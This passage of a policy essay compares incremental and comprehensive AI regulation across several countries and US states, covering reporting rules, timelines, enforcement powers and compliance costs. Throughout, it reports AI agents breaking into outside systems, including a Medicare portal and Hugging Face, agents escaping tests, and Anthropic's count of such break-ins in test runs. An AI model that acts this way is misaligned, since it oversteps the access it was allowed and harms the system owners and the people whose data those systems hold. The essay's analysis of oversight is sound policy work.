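
The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Information Age reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security as the reason. Withholding the findings may be justified, since they could reveal weaknesses in government systems, but it means outsiders can't check whether the new duties match what went wrong. For example, they can't tell whether a faster report from OpenAI would have let officials limit the damage.

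Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the June break-in would have violated the planned laws. The answer will depend on how the bill defines an incident. California's SB 53 also requires reports, but its threshold excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. Australia could make the same mistake if it required proof of serious harm, because Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

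The regulator will also need qualified staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

### India and Japan

India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, favored existing law over a new AI statute and recommended a national database of AI incidents and a review of current laws to find gaps. The government had already begun to address one gap. After a deepfake of an actress spread widely in November 2023, officials warned online platforms about their existing duties. The government proposed rules on labeling AI-generated content in October 2025, and binding rules took effect in February 2026.

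India took about 27 months to go from the scandal to a binding rule, but only four to go from the draft to the rule. The government did not need a new act of Parliament because an existing statute let it write rules for online platforms. Governments that follow the incremental approach could save a lot of time by giving regulators similar powers in advance. But a rule made this way may get much less public debate, which is Smith's complaint about the UK's cybersecurity clause.

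Japan wrote monitoring into law first. Its AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, requires the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and to respond with guidance. The act covers AI in general, but it is not a comprehensive AI statute in the usual sense. It imposes few specific duties on companies and no penalties, so although companies are supposed to cooperate with the government, officials cannot fine them under the act for refusing. The act may work well with companies that want good relations with the Japanese government, but less well with a foreign developer that has no office in the country.

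### The United States lost a reporting rule

In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives called for an incremental approach in a report with 89 recommendations. The task force advised Congress to ask whether each problem was new, let existing agencies lead in their own sectors, and revisit the subject as AI changed.

Soon afterward the federal government gave up one of its main sources of information. An October 2023 executive order had required companies training the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order might not have covered an agent's break-in, but it could have given companies an established way to contact the government. When the White House demanded immediate reports in October 2026, officials still had to design a process for receiving them.

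Congress closed one narrow gap with the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, and platforms had to comply with its removal rule from May 2026.

On broader rules, federal politicians have argued mostly about whether to stop the states from acting. In May 2025 the House voted to block the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and advisers to draft a national framework that would override many of them.

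Companies reasonably complain about having to follow up to 50 different laws, which is particularly hard for small firms. A good national law would solve this problem. But if Congress overrode the states without setting its own reporting rule, it would remove the country's only binding duties to report critical safety incidents at frontier developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois already allow for an equivalent federal rule.

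### How long does it take to close a gap?

The table shows the time from a public warning or formal proposal to the date a binding rule took effect. For gaps that are still open, the time runs to December 5, 2026.

| Gap | Warning or proposal | Rule in force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: making sexual deepfakes | April 2024 | February 2026 | 22 months |
| US: removing sexual deepfakes from platforms | June 2024 | May 2026 | 23 months |
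| India: labeling deepfakes | November 2023 | February 2026 | 27 months |
| Australia: disclosing automated decisions | February 2023 | December 10, 2026 | 46 months |
| UK: liability for harms from AI | February 2024 | None | 34 months so far |
| UK: access to models for testing | May 2024 | None | 30 months so far |
| UK: AI incident reporting | June 2024 | None | 29 months so far |
| Australia: duties for developers of general-purpose models | September 2024 | None | 27 months so far |

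These eight cases are not a random sample, and the starting dates are debatable. For example, campaigners were warning about sexual deepfakes well before 2024, and counting from an earlier date would make the times in the first two rows longer.

The four closed gaps took a median of 25 months to close. All four open gaps have already lasted longer than that, so the median will rise once they are included. Three of the closed gaps also concern deepfakes, which have obvious victims and few public defenders. Rules for frontier developers are harder to agree on because the worst harms have not happened and the companies have more to lose.

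Much of the delay can come after legislators have agreed on a rule. In February 2023, an official review in Australia recommended that organizations tell people how they use personal information in automated decisions. Parliament passed the change in late 2024 but gave organizations two years to prepare. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) gives the starting date as December 10, 2026. More than half of the 46 months between the recommendation and that date fall after Parliament acted. The American and British deepfake rules also started well after legislators passed them.

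In the earlier invented example, waiting was cheaper than a permanent early rule if the whole delay, from the start of the harm to the government's response, was shorter than about 53 months. A government that takes 25 months to respond to a warning would need the warning within about 28 months of the harm beginning, and one that takes 46 months would need it within about seven. Few AI monitoring systems are likely to detect a harm such as biased hiring that quickly.

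### Did the approach work?

Australia offers the best evidence for the incremental approach. A small incident revealed a specific gap, a review examined it, and the government proposed duties for a limited group of companies. In 2024, few legislators would have thought to regulate an unreleased model that broke into a health portal while doing research. A law written then might have covered only released products and missed the problem. Waiting gave the drafters better information, and the incident did little harm because the agent apparently saw no patient records.

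The opposing argument is that governments knew about the important gaps and left them open until they were embarrassed. In the first half of 2024, British committees and researchers identified problems with liability, access to models and incident reporting. All three were on the list of ten gaps in November 2026. Australia had proposed duties for general-purpose models two years before it announced its new plan.

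The choice between these readings depends partly on the date from which the delay is measured. If Australia's notification duty begins in June 2027, that would be nine months after OpenAI's email, which is quick for a new law, but 33 months after the government first proposed mandatory guardrails. Counting from the email is fairer for a rule about runaway agents, which the guardrails were not designed to address, while counting from the proposal is fairer for basic duties to test models and manage risks, which the government had already considered and dropped.

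A lack of evidence may justify the delay in restricting companies, but not the delay in requiring reports. In Australia, evidence did lead to a planned rule, but the government learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to send an email, not through any monitoring of its own. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the government might still not know, and its planned law might have no notification duty.

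Relying on scandals also favors some victims over others. A break-in at a government website got the prime minister's attention within weeks. Unfair job rejections are unlikely to get similar attention. Even a scandal may not be enough to prompt a law: British ministers knew about the break-ins in Australia and elsewhere but still put an international agreement ahead of an AI bill.

The UK and Australia both relied on existing law, which is the cheaper half of the incremental approach, and did much less monitoring. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well the approach would work with good monitoring from the start, but it suggests that such monitoring is politically hard to get. A minister who funds a serious search for gaps will probably find some, and will then have to explain why the government has not filled them. One remedy would be to put an independent body in charge of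 the search and require the government to respond by a fixed date.

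## Does a comprehensive AI statute do better?

The UK and Australia spent years discussing gaps that a broad law might have closed in advance. The EU, South Korea and the US state of Colorado passed such laws in 2024. The EU's law gives officials powers over AI developers that British and Australian ministers still lack, but its requirements for hiring software do not yet apply. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

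### The case for a single law

A comprehensive statute can protect people who will never learn that AI harmed them. The EU AI Act will require the provider of a hiring tool to check its training data for bias before selling it. A rejected applicant won't have to discover the software, find a lawyer and prove discrimination, as the people suing Workday are still trying to do.

A statute can also put one authority in charge. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator. After OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the company reported the break-in to an address for public tips. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models know to contact the AI Office.

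Companies also benefit if they know what the law requires while they are still designing a product. Under existing law, they may wait years for a court to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product.

Critics reply that one law for every sector is expensive, duplicates rules that sectors already have, and relies on definitions that new technology soon makes obsolete. The history of the EU AI Act supports the complaints about duplication and definitions better than the one about cost.

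### How ChatGPT changed the EU's law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it did not clearly fit any of the draft's categories.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the Act, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published AI regulation proposal includes monitoring requirements for "high-risk" AI systems*. The Council's version mentioned general-purpose AI but left most details for later. The European Parliament proposed specific duties for these systems in June 2023, and the Council gave the Act final approval in May 2024.

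Legislators could add these duties because they were still negotiating. If they had finished in mid-2022, they would have had to amend a new law almost immediately or leave the most popular AI products largely outside it. Definitions became a problem again in 2026, when agents escaped from tests and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act's testing exemption still applied.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

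The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which European standards bodies are still writing. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards and expected most at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. A company might need 6 to 12 months to apply just one standard, but the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026.

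The EU therefore changed the law in July 2026, delaying the duties for hiring tools by 16 months. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments to the Act. Legislators explained in the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

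| EU rule | First proposed | Start date | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| Specific duties for general-purpose models | June 2023 | August 2025 | 26 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |

The UK, the US, India and Australia each took between 22 and 46 months to close a narrow gap in the law. The EU matched that pace with its rules for general-purpose models, which cover a small group of developers and resemble a narrow law inside a broad one. It has been much slower with its rules for hiring tools.

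The delay also lets more systems escape the rules. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they will apply to it only once the company significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years without complying. Most AI software changes often, so this exemption may not matter much, but it gives a company a reason not to fix a biased tool if the fix would count as a significant change.

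### The EU had to fill gaps too

The original Act did not specifically ban AI tools that "undress" people in photographs. As these tools spread, legislators amended it in 2026 to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal and ten months after Britain made it a crime to create such images.

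The British offense applies to people who make or request the images. The EU ban also covers the company that supplies the tool, if it designed the tool to make such images or if the tool foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The EU could act fairly quickly because legislators were already negotiating the amendments. British ministers similarly added AI powers to a cybersecurity bill.

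The Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to look for discrimination. But an employer can introduce bias through the way it uses a tool, and systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate. The amendments also extend the permission, with the same safeguards, to employers and other users of high-risk systems and to companies that make or use other AI systems.

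The amendments also reduced duplication for companies that build AI into machinery, which had faced both the AI Act and a separate machine safety law. The EU has moved most of these companies' AI requirements into the machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028. This brings the EU closer to the sector-by-sector approach that the UK prefers.

Legislators who pass a comprehensive statute therefore still have to look for gaps, but they can attach new rules to the enforcement system it creates.

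### What the Commission can do now

The Commission's new powers over developers of general-purpose models include more than fines. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require a company to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

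The British committee that listed ten gaps in November 2026 found that the UK had no legal power to examine models or halt their use, and no mandatory incident reporting. The EU has both powers and requires incidents to be reported.

The 2026 amendments also strengthened the AI Office's powers over some AI systems, including those whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. Such an order could stop the company from losing logs that investigators need after an incident. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But officials cannot enter offices in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

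Using these powers requires staff. The EU unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU has a single authority for only part of the law. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their main point of contact.

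Officials also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog. Uuk describes a November open letter that urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may help, but the office has yet to open a formal investigation, so its strongest powers remain untested.

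### Where the 17% figure came from

Opponents of the Act often cite an estimate that it will add 17% to the cost of AI. The number comes from a study that the research institute CEPS and two consulting firms wrote for the Commission. When the study came out in April 2021, DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described the figure as a share of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*).

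*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a rebuttal by the study's own team, explains that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed would be 10% of all AI systems. Even then, it applied in full only to a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. The paper concludes that the think tank had probably multiplied 17% by all AI investment.

If a company spends €1 million on a hiring tool and has never checked its data, documented its work or planned for human oversight, the estimate implies about €170,000 in extra costs. A company that spends €1 million on a spam filter would pay nothing to meet these requirements. If 10% of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, the average extra cost is at most 1.7% of all AI spending, and the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. With the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, the average would be about 0.9%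 to 2.6%.

The Act could still be expensive for some small companies. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defends counting this cost, while Commission staff say including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. A medical device company probably does, but a startup with ten employees may not. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler version of the quality management system.

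Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a more recent estimate from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, which expects compliance to cost companies about €3.3 billion a year. That is roughly half the think tank's yearly figure and five times the one implied by CEPS's assumptions, though the three estimates may not cover the same costs. All of these figures are forecasts, and nobody has measured the cost of the high-risk duties because no company has yet had to comply with them. The 17% figure also describes a 2021 draft that lacked the later rules for general-purpose models.

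### South Korea's light penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care. They must also manage the risks of high-impact systems, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The representative gives officials someone to contact, which Japan's law does not guarantee.

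The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is a small sum for a large developer. The government also promised to impose no fines for at least the first year and to limit investigations during that time mostly to serious cases, such as deaths. South Korea's duties took effect much sooner than the EU's, but companies that ignore them have so far faced little risk of serious punishment.

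### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. It required companies that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to run risk-management programs and assess their systems' impacts. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

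Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on April 27, 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programs. It concentrates on telling people about AI and letting them challenge its decisions. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the main duties, which start on January 1, 2027. Companies must:

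- notify people when they use AI that materially influences an important decision;
- explain the AI's role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision;
- let people correct false personal data; and
- let them ask a human to reconsider.

Until 2030, the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before taking it to court.

A rejected job applicant in Colorado will therefore learn that software played a part, which many people in Derek Mobley's position do not know. But the state will have taken more than two and a half years to get from its first law to a working rule. The original law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If legislators had begun with disclosure alone, they might have protected applicants sooner.

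### Nobody has compared the harm

No data yet show whether people suffer less harm from AI under a comprehensive statute than under existing law with narrow additions. The EU's high-risk duties have not started, South Korea has delayed its fines, and Colorado's first law never applied. The public incident databases can't settle the question either, since they don't show rates of harm.

Even good data would be hard to interpret. If a developer fixed a model to comply with the EU's law and released the same version everywhere, British users would benefit too. A comparison might then show no difference between the EU and the UK even though the law had worked.

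Hiring may offer the best chance of a fair test. Researchers could send matched fictional applications to employers in the EU and the UK before and after December 2027, then check whether the gap in callbacks between equally qualified men and women narrowed more in the EU. They would have to start soon to get a reliable baseline.

### Laws that are easier to change

Governments can also combine the two approaches in a framework law, where the legislature sets the goals and limits and a regulator writes the detailed rules. The EU AI Act partly works this way. The Commission can change the computing threshold for the most powerful models and add new uses to the high-risk list. The Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. However, the Commission can add only uses in areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education, so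 it could not use this power to regulate agents that break into computers.

The details may arrive too late for companies to prepare. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on October 6, less than three months before the new law takes effect, and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise doesn't bind the state and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules.

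The Commission tried to solve the same problem in November 2025 by proposing to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. A flexible date is fairer to companies, but it lets the people writing the standards postpone the law by working slowly. It therefore needs a final deadline, which the Commission's proposal set for December 2027.

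A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators renew it. The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's rule-making powers, which renew automatically after five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The default matters most when legislators can't agree. Colorado's legislators deadlocked in 2025, and if a sunset clause had taken effect that year, it could have ended a useful rule along with a bad one. It may be better to put sunset clauses on costly restrictions and make reporting duties permanent, since legislators need the reports to decide whether to renew the restrictions.

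Colorado and the EU also show that legislators can change a broad AI law within about two years, despite fears that early laws become entrenched. But in both places, most of the rules they relaxed had not yet taken effect. Rules are probably harder to change once companies have reorganized around them.

A legislature could also decide in advance what evidence would bring a stricter rule into force, which would avoid years of argument about whether the evidence was strong enough. Suppose a law required an independent audit whenever a developer's agents broke into outside systems more than once per 100,000 test runs. Anthropic found three such incidents in about 141,000 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000, so it would need an audit.

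It would also reward companies for not looking for incidents. A developer that never searched its records would find none and avoid the audit, and one that ran thousands of easy tests could lower its incident rate. The law would therefore have to require a search, let outsiders check a sample, and order an audit if the records were missing. For catastrophic risks, the trigger would have to be a warning sign, such as a near miss or a dangerous ability found in testing.
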